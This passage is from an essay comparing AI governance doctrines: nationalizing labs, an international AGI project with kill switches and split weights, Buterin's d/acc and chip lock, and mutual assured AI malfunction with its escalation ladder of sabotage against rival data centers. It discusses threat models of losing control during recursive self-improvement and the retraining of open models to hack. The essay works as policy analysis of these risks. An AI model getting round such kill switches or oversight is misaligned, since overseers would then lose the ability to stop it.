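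Public ownership would be a much bigger change. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he followed up with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He argues that a few oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public should take it from them without paying. He would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

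The state would then own the weights, but that wouldn't determine who would command the project or who would get access. A nationalized lab could answer to the Pentagon, an independent board or the president personally. Ackerman worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but seizing the companies under a defense law could easily make that permanent. Taking them without payment would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman acknowledges that France paid owners large sums when it nationalized industries in the 1980s.

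The US government has been moving toward a milder form of ownership by taking stakes in private companies. Mike Masnick of Techdirt accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for this in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026). A minority stake brings the government revenue and perhaps some votes, but not control of a lab. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes central control of any kind in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution has produced calls for the government to manage or own the new technology. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong for a technology that resembles a weapon.

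### An international project

The research group Forethought worked out the most detailed design in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It modeled the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a precedent because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce.

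In *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought proposes nine founding members. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. Members would agree not to run very large training runs elsewhere without the project's approval.

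The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so if all eight voted with the United States, they would together have 67%, just over two-thirds. No major decision could pass without the United States, because everyone else together would have only 48%.

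A powerful project could ignore its own voting rules, so Forethought adds physical checks. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centers. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. Forethought admits that the US government might not accept the kill switches. Splitting the weights also gives less protection than it seems to, because someone has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the computers would be in the United States.

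Countries that neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission would be in good standing. They would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought doesn't plan to continue this work, and the note's author has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

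### What the Genesis Mission centralizes

The US government does have a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the program, whose goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the department describes the program as combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities into one system. This centralizes only the government's own scientific resources.

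The frontier companies take part in the Genesis Mission as suppliers and partners. In *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Wilkinson (2026) reports that 11 firms committed AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Under this arrangement, the companies stay separate and keep their own model weights, and the Energy Department has no say over when they train or release a model.

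By October the Genesis Mission had a first-year cohort of 297 projects, which the Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, presented as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science. EconoTimes (2026), in *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, reports that the department received more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. Genesis could give officials useful experience with large AI systems, but it is a research program that buys from the frontier labs. Turning it into Aschenbrenner's project would take new authority over those labs and vastly more money.

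### The case for one guarded project

Security is the main reason to bring in the state. Aschenbrenner expects that Chinese intelligence will eventually make stealing model weights its top priority, and he thinks no private company could withstand that. An adequate defense would include extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centers. A startup that tried this alone would lose many of its best people to competitors. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, judging that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already, which would mean that the labs' research also benefits China.

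A single project would also end the race between American firms. Amodei hopes the companies can agree to slow down together, but in a merged project, one director could order a delay. Aschenbrenner thinks this matters most during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI and regulators who need years of hearings could not keep up. He isn't confident that a government project would handle such a period competently, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

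Bostrom's urn suggests another reason to limit the number of projects. If each attempt to build superintelligence has a 5% chance of producing a system nobody can control, and one such system is enough for catastrophe, five independent attempts carry a risk of about 23%. However, the attempts would be far from independent if the labs use similar methods, since a flaw in one would probably appear in the others. A single project might also make more mistakes than any of the five if nobody outside it were skilled enough to find them.

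The last argument is about legitimacy. Few people would want a company's chief executive to command a nuclear arsenal, and superintelligence may be at least as powerful. Democracies have centuries of practice at controlling armies through courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner observes that the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed when first tested. He is right that a private monopoly on such a weapon would be worse than an accountable public one. But a public project could also make a coup easier, because those checks on the military depend partly on soldiers and officials whom AI might replace.

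### Merging the labs and racing with China

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought test several of these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that merging the labs would reduce racing within the United States, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and compete to look responsible.

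A government AGI project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Merging the labs would pool their chips, which should speed up American work and widen the lead. The United States could then slow down at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by centralizing too, and it might do so more effectively.

A made-up example shows how much China's response matters. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 33 months away, a lead of 9 months. If merging its labs makes American work a third faster, the United States needs 18 months and its lead grows to 15. If China then merges its labs and gets the same speedup, it needs just under 25 months, and the American lead shrinks to less than 7. Both countries also reach AGI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

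A single project might not lengthen the American lead at all. It would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might be provoked into slowing it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even if the lead grew, the government might not use it to pause. If politicians had sold the project to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a pause while winning.

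### One target or several

The case for merging projects seems clearer when it comes to information security. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on each, and better access to the government's own protection. If there are several projects, a thief can target the one with the weakest security.

If each of three labs had a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. A single project with equally good security would face a 20% risk. But it would be the only American target worth attacking, so spies would try harder and start earlier. If their extra effort raised the risk above 49%, merging the labs would make theft more likely.

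The government could also protect the labs without merging them. If its help cut each lab's risk of theft to 10%, the chance of at least one theft among the three would fall to 27%. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project has more people and buildings to watch, and could end up with more ways for a thief to get in than several small ones.

They conclude that merging would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Tighter security would stop most thieves, but China has the skill to keep trying, and a merger would give it more reason to. This distinction is plausible and weakens the argument that a government project is necessary to protect the lead over China.

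Overall, they guess that centralizing would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they stress their uncertainty. This guess depends partly on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause catastrophe. Someone who put the risk at 50% would care more about the ability to pause, and could reasonably accept a more dangerous concentration of power to get it.

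### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence but argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. Advocates of racing assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that states understand this and want to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and have a strong reason to sabotage or attack it before it succeeded.

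The United States could avoid this danger in three cases, but none of them supports racing. If its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but huge data centers and their power use are hard to conceal. If its rivals expected to win themselves, the race would be so close that it would leave no time for safety work.

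The stronger security that Aschenbrenner wants could reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of war, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the weights may decide to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The same premises imply a higher risk of losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage would probably require the leader's AI to improve so fast that no rival could catch up. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether their control methods still worked.

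Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is more than 1/9. This is why they think even far from perfect inspections could prevent a race.

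The result depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, p has to be more than 1/2. Above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A government that expected to win and trusted its engineers might well value victory that highly, which was also the problem with Tegmark's argument.

Inspectors would also have to recognize a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because such a project would need the largest data centers and would be separate from the civilian economy. They concede that this would be harder if training runs were smaller or more scattered, or if companies trained their commercial models and their most dangerous ones in the same buildings.

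The argument applies most strongly to the Commission's program, because its declared purpose is to race. It is weaker against a project a government sets up mainly to secure the weights and slow down, although a rival would have trouble telling the two apart from outside.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could harm millions of people, but the harm would come later, when others misuse a model the company has released. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, adaptable tool to the public. The kind of chain of command that controls a nuclear launch can't control what millions of users do with such a tool. A government project would therefore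 solve this problem only by restricting access, which would also deny people most of the benefits.

Gibbons thinks the comparison is still useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. This is a problem for anyone who proposes nuclear command as the model for AI, because moving the decision from a company's chief executive to the president would still leave it with one person.

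The original project also had a head start on industry that today's government lacks. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize AI development. Washington would have to take over an existing industry with owners, customers and foreign competitors.

The Manhattan Project is also a weak argument for racing. The United States began it largely from fear of a German bomb, but an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022) recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash program by June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States was therefore racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. Two secret AGI projects could make the same mistake if each treated the other's silence as evidence of progress.

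### A single center

A merged or nationalized project would be the most centralized of the four doctrines within a country. The government that commands the army and the police would also control the strongest AI, with no domestic competitor able to check its work. The Commission's program is the exception because it would leave several companies at the frontier. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a narrower project that would only pretrain models and test their safety. The project would have to share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. That would spread the benefits more widely, but the government could change the rules once it no longer needed the companies.

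So much control is hard to justify unless AI helps attackers more than defenders. Aschenbrenner warns that publishing the weights of the most advanced systems would arm every rogue state and terrorist group, but he is content for open models to trail the frontier by a couple of years. A superintelligence would be as capable of harm after two years as when it was new, so this is safe only if defenders use the delay to get ahead. In effect, he assumes the attackers' advantage will be temporary. If he is right, the monopoly could be temporary too, but he sets no date for ending it. Forethought's draft treaty is more careful, since members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

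The project-security balance also has to favor the defender, against both theft and attack. Guards and vetting help prevent theft, but Katzke and Futerman point out that concentrating everything in one heavily secured project makes it more vulnerable to a single strike. A government could spread the data centers out, but it would then have more sites to guard.

The international version would give America's allies influence. They could block a major decision by acting together, and the kill switches might let them stop the machines. But control would remain centralized, moving only from the US government to a board on which that government holds 52% of the votes. A company in Canada or a government in Brazil that wanted to train its own frontier model would still need the project's permission, and would face consequences for proceeding without it.

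## Open-source pluralism and defensive technology

The entente and a government AGI project would both keep the strongest AI in few hands. Open-source pluralists think this concentration is the danger. They would let a Canadian company or the Brazilian government download a strong model and adapt it without asking anyone's permission.

The best-known advocates of pluralism make quite different claims. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, thinks wide access is itself a check on power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should make itself harder to hurt and stop trying to control who has AI. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks spreading power is safe only if people build defensive technology faster than offensive technology.

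### Access as a check on power

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 model. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as the free Linux overtook proprietary versions of Unix. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can run them on far more computers than criminals can, and so keep the criminals in check. He also doubted that closing models would keep China from getting them, since a spy can carry the weights away on a thumb drive.

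The argument about size fits software better than biology. An institution that searches nine times as hard as an attacker can find most of a program's flaws first, as in the ten-flaw example. Extra computing power does much less against a biological virus that is already spreading. Many likely targets, such as small hospitals, also have little computing power of their own.

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's business interest in releasing its models openly. The company did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little revenue by giving them away. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and the company later withheld the weights of its best models, which outside users had no way to prevent.

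He still defends the principle, writing in a 2026 manifesto that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and that the best path is to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this argument treats AI safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether anyone can control the systems. Newton also finds no answer in the manifesto to harms that society can't fix by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

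### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, which would give people time to notice problems and adapt.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing for harm so that it does less damage. They would put most defenses outside the model. A model writing a friendly email to an employee can't determine whether the sender is a colleague or a thief, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They oppose nonproliferation partly because governments would struggle to enforce it and because it would make society depend on a few models, so that one flaw or leak could hurt everybody.

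This is good advice for most kinds of harm, but slow adoption holds back defenders more than attackers. A hospital has to find money for new software, test it and train its staff, while a criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out. If institutions change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, resilience will come slowly too.

### The reasoning behind d/acc

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, because some technologies can offset the harm that others do. He developed this into a program in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration."

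Buterin starts from a claim close to Jervis's, that decentralized and democratic societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, they tend to face a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. He concludes that anyone who wants a pluralistic order should try to shift the offense-defense balance toward defense, by building things that protect people without giving a central authority more power.

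Buterin explains the program by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defense, it becomes something like a decentralized version of effective accelerationism (e/acc), which favors advancing technology as fast as possible. He thinks this might prevent one group's dictatorship but would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently. Without decentralization, a central authority can be the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Without acceleration, society gives up technology's benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that holding back can work for a while, as it has so far with nuclear weapons.

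### Building the defenses

Buterin illustrates biological defense with an imagined outbreak in 2042. In his scenario, wastewater monitoring has caught previous outbreaks early. Buildings already filter their air, people carry pocket testers that detect the new virus after a software update, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the pandemic fades within two months.

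A made-up example shows how such measures combine. Suppose each person with a virus would infect four others on average. If filters halve this to 2, and 60% of infected people then stay home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would instead infect 12 others, roughly as with measles, the same measures lower the average only to 2.4, and the virus keeps spreading.

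The big advantage of filters over vaccines is that nobody needs to know the pathogen in advance. Each building's owner can also install them without a central authority to run them. But a free society can't count on 60% compliance, and refitting most of the world's buildings would take many years.

Buterin puts much of his hope for cyberdefense in formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike ordinary testing, which finds flaws one at a time, a proof can rule out a whole class of them, and anyone can check it by computer without trusting the programmer. Sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another, limits the damage when an attacker gets in. These methods could bring defenders closer to covering the whole attack surface, though a proof doesn't catch errors in the specification itself, and much of the world runs on old code.

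Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a fact about some data without revealing the data. In Buterin's outbreak scenario, thousands of people share air-quality readings this way, so no health agency needs a file on their movements. He also wants more openness in public debate, through tools such as prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. For physical resilience, he favors solar panels and batteries, since a town with its own power is harder to shut down from outside.

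AI may also weaken some of these defenses. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's October 2026 warning that advances in AI could undermine the cryptography behind encrypted messages and digital assets. By early December, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* (2026) that some of AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A program that relies on cryptography to replace trusted institutions is badly exposed to unexpected advances of this kind.

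Defensive technology is also hard to fund. A filter in one building also protects people who didn't pay for it, so markets tend to supply too few. Decentralization makes this worse because a company without a point of control has less to charge for, and Buterin concedes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. His latest remedy is "deep funding", in which human jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other questions. He prefers narrow questions because people handle large numbers badly. In one well-known study, people would pay about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Deep funding has not yet paid for anything on the scale of refitting a country's buildings.

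### The brakes Buterin accepts

Buterin found the most compelling objection to his first essay in the response from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, society has to slow down the dangerous technologies, not just speed up the good ones and hope they arrive in time.

Buterin first proposes making users liable for harm caused by their AI, because they decide what it does. He would extend liability to the companies that deploy and develop it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to do great harm, which would give everyone with a data center or a laboratory a reason to secure it. Lawsuits would do little to restrain militaries, though, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence.

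If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Makers of industrial AI chips would build in a lock that required weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

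Buterin favors decentralization, so it is surprising that he accepts this much central power. He argues that the signers could stop everyone but could not give anyone an advantage. He contrasts his proposal with Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States should win a decisive advantage and then force limits on China. He thinks that approach could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. However, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI by refusing to sign, and so could a government that took control of one of them. Chips sold before the rule took effect would also have no lock.

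Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He estimates that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. Both measures are therefore useful only if the defenses are ready by the time the measures stop working.

### The case for many holders

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticizes the plan in which responsible companies build up a lead, pause together and use the lead to work on safety. Buterin asks what would happen if everyone who felt sure they were the good guys did the same. He sees the careful version of the plan as equivalent to the openly nationalist one, since both tell the good side to speed up before the bad side becomes dangerous. He claims only medium confidence in these arguments. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also warns that labs following the plan could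 come to see one another's progress as a threat. He would physically split model weights across several jurisdictions, much as Forethought would.

The strongest argument for having many holders of strong AI is that nobody can capture all of them at once. Suppose five groups hold it and each independently has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000, compared with one in ten if a single group holds everything. But the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Having many holders therefore helps a great deal if the others can restrain a group that turns tyrannical, but makes things worse if a single such group can do irreparable damage.

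Openness also lets more people look for flaws. Outside researchers can examine a model's weights, attack it in ways its developer didn't think of, and publish what they find without fear of losing access. This works less well for models than for ordinary open-source software. A programmer can read faulty code and correct it, but nobody can yet work out most of what a model's weights do, and a corrected release doesn't replace copies people have already downloaded.

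The argument for open-source AI with the widest appeal may be that it gives everybody else access. Buterin recalls how countries outside Europe that had not industrialized fared against industrialized opponents in the nineteenth century. He doubts that AI companies' plans to share the wealth would help much. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his complaint that such plans could mainly benefit citizens of the company's own country and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends the plan Buterin attacks, but grants that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that they could determine whether people are independent of corporations or subject to them in the future.

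Free weights can still create dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's AI strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, because Chinese companies give the model away and sell the technology around it. This dependence is a real drawback, but a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with the supplier, whereas a foreign company can switch off a cloud service.

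### Releases that nobody can undo

The main objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. A company can block a criminal from using a closed model, or quickly fix the model. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Safeguards don't solve this, because even if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone who downloads it can retrain it to hack.

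The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, replies that the weights alone don't give an attacker a frontier model's real abilities, because the attacker also needs enough computers to run it and good tools around it. He also faults critics for assuming that the gap between open and closed models never changes. The need for computers limits amateurs and gives police and cloud companies something to watch. It is much less of an obstacle to a rich criminal gang or a government, and that obstacle shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

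Alexander is neutral about open weights and would wait. He expects the first serious AI-assisted hacks to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which governments will panic and ban open models. He thinks there would also be a warning with bioterrorism, since AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is moving so fast, that there may be no attempts between those two points.

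Copies of the models used in the first attacks would also remain on thousands of hard drives after a ban, and better tools could make them more dangerous later. Waiting for a small disaster before imposing a ban works only if the models released by then can't cause a large one.

Fast progress makes this gamble worse. Buterin says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Attackers get a new model within a day, while manufacturing vaccines and installing filters takes longer. Defenders do get some time to fix flaws before open models catch up with closed ones. A pluralist might well prefer to make this delay deliberate, but someone would then have to decide who gets early access and when it ends.

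Openness also spreads AI less than it seems to, because most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. Alexander finds this reassuring. For a pluralist it is a weakness, because the few firms that can afford to train strong models still decide what to release, and they can change their minds, as Meta did.

### Openness in Washington and Beijing

The US government has mostly supported open models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers choose between open and closed release but promised federal support for open models, partly because they could become global standards. In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter in favor of open weights. Anthropic did not sign it. The company supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have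 dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Many of the signers would profit from open models, which need chips and cloud services, and Anthropic would profit from fewer free competitors. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow.

In August 2026 the White House briefed AI companies on a plan for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The plan exempts American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might test them later if their abilities jump. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because nobody can withdraw it afterward, though the exemption makes sense if open models are too weak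 to be dangerous. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still hadn't published the framework, which leaves its coverage unclear.

Support for open-weight AI is also limited. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

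The best open models come from China, which complicates American policy. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the White House accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a split in Washington between people who want to restrict Chinese models and engineers who have come to rely on them. Fedasiuk would punish fraud by particular labs and leave open models alone. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the United States was using narrow measures, such as bans on government purchases, but had not banned Chinese open models or put their makers on its export blacklist.

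China's openness may not last either. In September 2025, Alibaba, one of the most generous publishers of open models, offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing new models, though it couldn't recall the ones already out.

### How far open models trail

Alexander puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier and writes that the gap has stayed about that size for several years. This fits Amodei's November estimate of the American lead over Chinese models. In July, Artzi thought a recent step had closed much of the gap.

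A single number hides differences between tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI agent had to measure how a material conducts heat, using a simulator whose physics might be wrong. When the physics was wrong, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and open-weight models failed even at their highest settings. An open model can therefore be nearly as good as a closed one at routine coding but much worse at noticing that its tools are giving it wrong results. The comparison also leaves out models that companies use internally and haven't released.

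### Rough parity

Open-source pluralism is the most pluralistic of the four doctrines because it would let nearly anyone hold strong AI and give nobody the job of policing the rest. Its supporters might add that courts and police would still punish people who misuse AI. The main exception is Buterin's emergency lock, which he intends to be temporary.

All three versions depend on defenders having the advantage over people who misuse AI. Zuckerberg expects large institutions to secure that advantage by outspending criminals, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary institutions to adapt in time. Buterin assumes only that people can shift the balance toward defenders if they work at it. Because this is the weakest assumption of the three, his version is the most defensible, but it also implies that defenses should exist before ever stronger models are released. His sympathy for open-weight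 labs is hard to reconcile with that unless their models stay far enough behind the frontier.

Pluralism also needs the leading actors to stay roughly equal. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Buterin explained why they might not. Each AI keeps the same share of power if they all grow exponentially, but a small lead gets bigger if the growth rate rises as AI improves.

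For example, suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability. Starting from ability a, it reaches

a / (1 − at)

after time t. Let one lab start at 1.1 and another at 1. After 0.8 units of time they are at about 9.2 and 5, so a lead of 10% has become one of more than 80%. After 0.9 units they are at 110 and 10. Real growth would hit limits long before the formula reaches infinity, but the leader might be able to dominate the others by then.

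Open releases counter this by letting trailing developers copy what the leader publishes. But those developers can't copy a model that a company keeps for its own research, and a company that is pulling ahead has the most reason to keep its best model private. Buterin's chip lock could still stop such a company, but only if governments had agreed to it and manufacturers had built it into the chips before the company pulled ahead.

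## Deterrence by mutual assured AI malfunction

Unlike Buterin's chip lock, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could start without governments agreeing to it in advance, because any state able to sabotage a rival's project can threaten to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the doctrine in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that states are already drifting toward a standoff based on such threats and should make it safer.

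### Why rivals would threaten sabotage

The argument has three premises:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence endangers all its rivals. If it controls the AI, it could develop weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, everyone might die.
2. Rivals can disrupt such a project before it succeeds, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers and a fragile supply of chips.
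3. States that can prevent a threat to their survival will not sit and wait for it.

Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and states will hold back from making such a bid.

The argument for MAIM holds whether or not anyone can control a superintelligence. Tegmark's case for restraint won't persuade a government that trusts its own engineers to control one. Under MAIM, that government's rivals restrain it, and they have a reason to stop the project whether its engineers are competent or not. Promises would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

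China would have little to fear from an American superintelligence if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore worry most about intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human in the loop and each generation builds the next. If the leader started a recursion first, a lead of a few months could become enormous. People would also be most likely to lose control of AI during a recursion, because they would be supervising very little while it changed fastest.

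The three authors also made their case in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they asked how the United States might reasonably respond if Beijing took the lead and neared this point. Americans who would want Washington to act should expect Beijing to want to act against an American project.

The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage or threaten any bid for dominance, and it recommends that states keep their AI projects open to sabotage and build rules around the threat. Critics have complained that it blurs the prediction with the recommendation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, and Katzke and Futerman used much the same expectation to argue against racing. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation dangerous.

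### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and his coauthors arrange the responses available to states under MAIM as an escalation ladder. It starts with spying and covert interference with a rival's project, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and their supporting infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would normally start low and climb only if its rival kept going. This gives the rival several chances to back down, and each step makes the next threat more believable.

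*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond. They would build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also try to distinguish bids for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, at first through espionage and later through inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center running a consumer chatbot.

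The strangest measure is for states to avoid hardening their AI projects too much. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their own missile defenses, partly so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Delaney applies this logic to computer security in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He suggests that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals could then neither see what the labs were doing nor stop them by means less violent than a missile strike.

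*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to MAIM, warns that AI may make surveillance good enough to catch saboteurs and that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Protecting a project against sabotage can therefore make the standoff more violent without ending it.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

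Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It does not work against terrorists, who have no data centers that could be attacked, so the paper also proposes nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities and their inputs away from them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, developers would protect model weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse.

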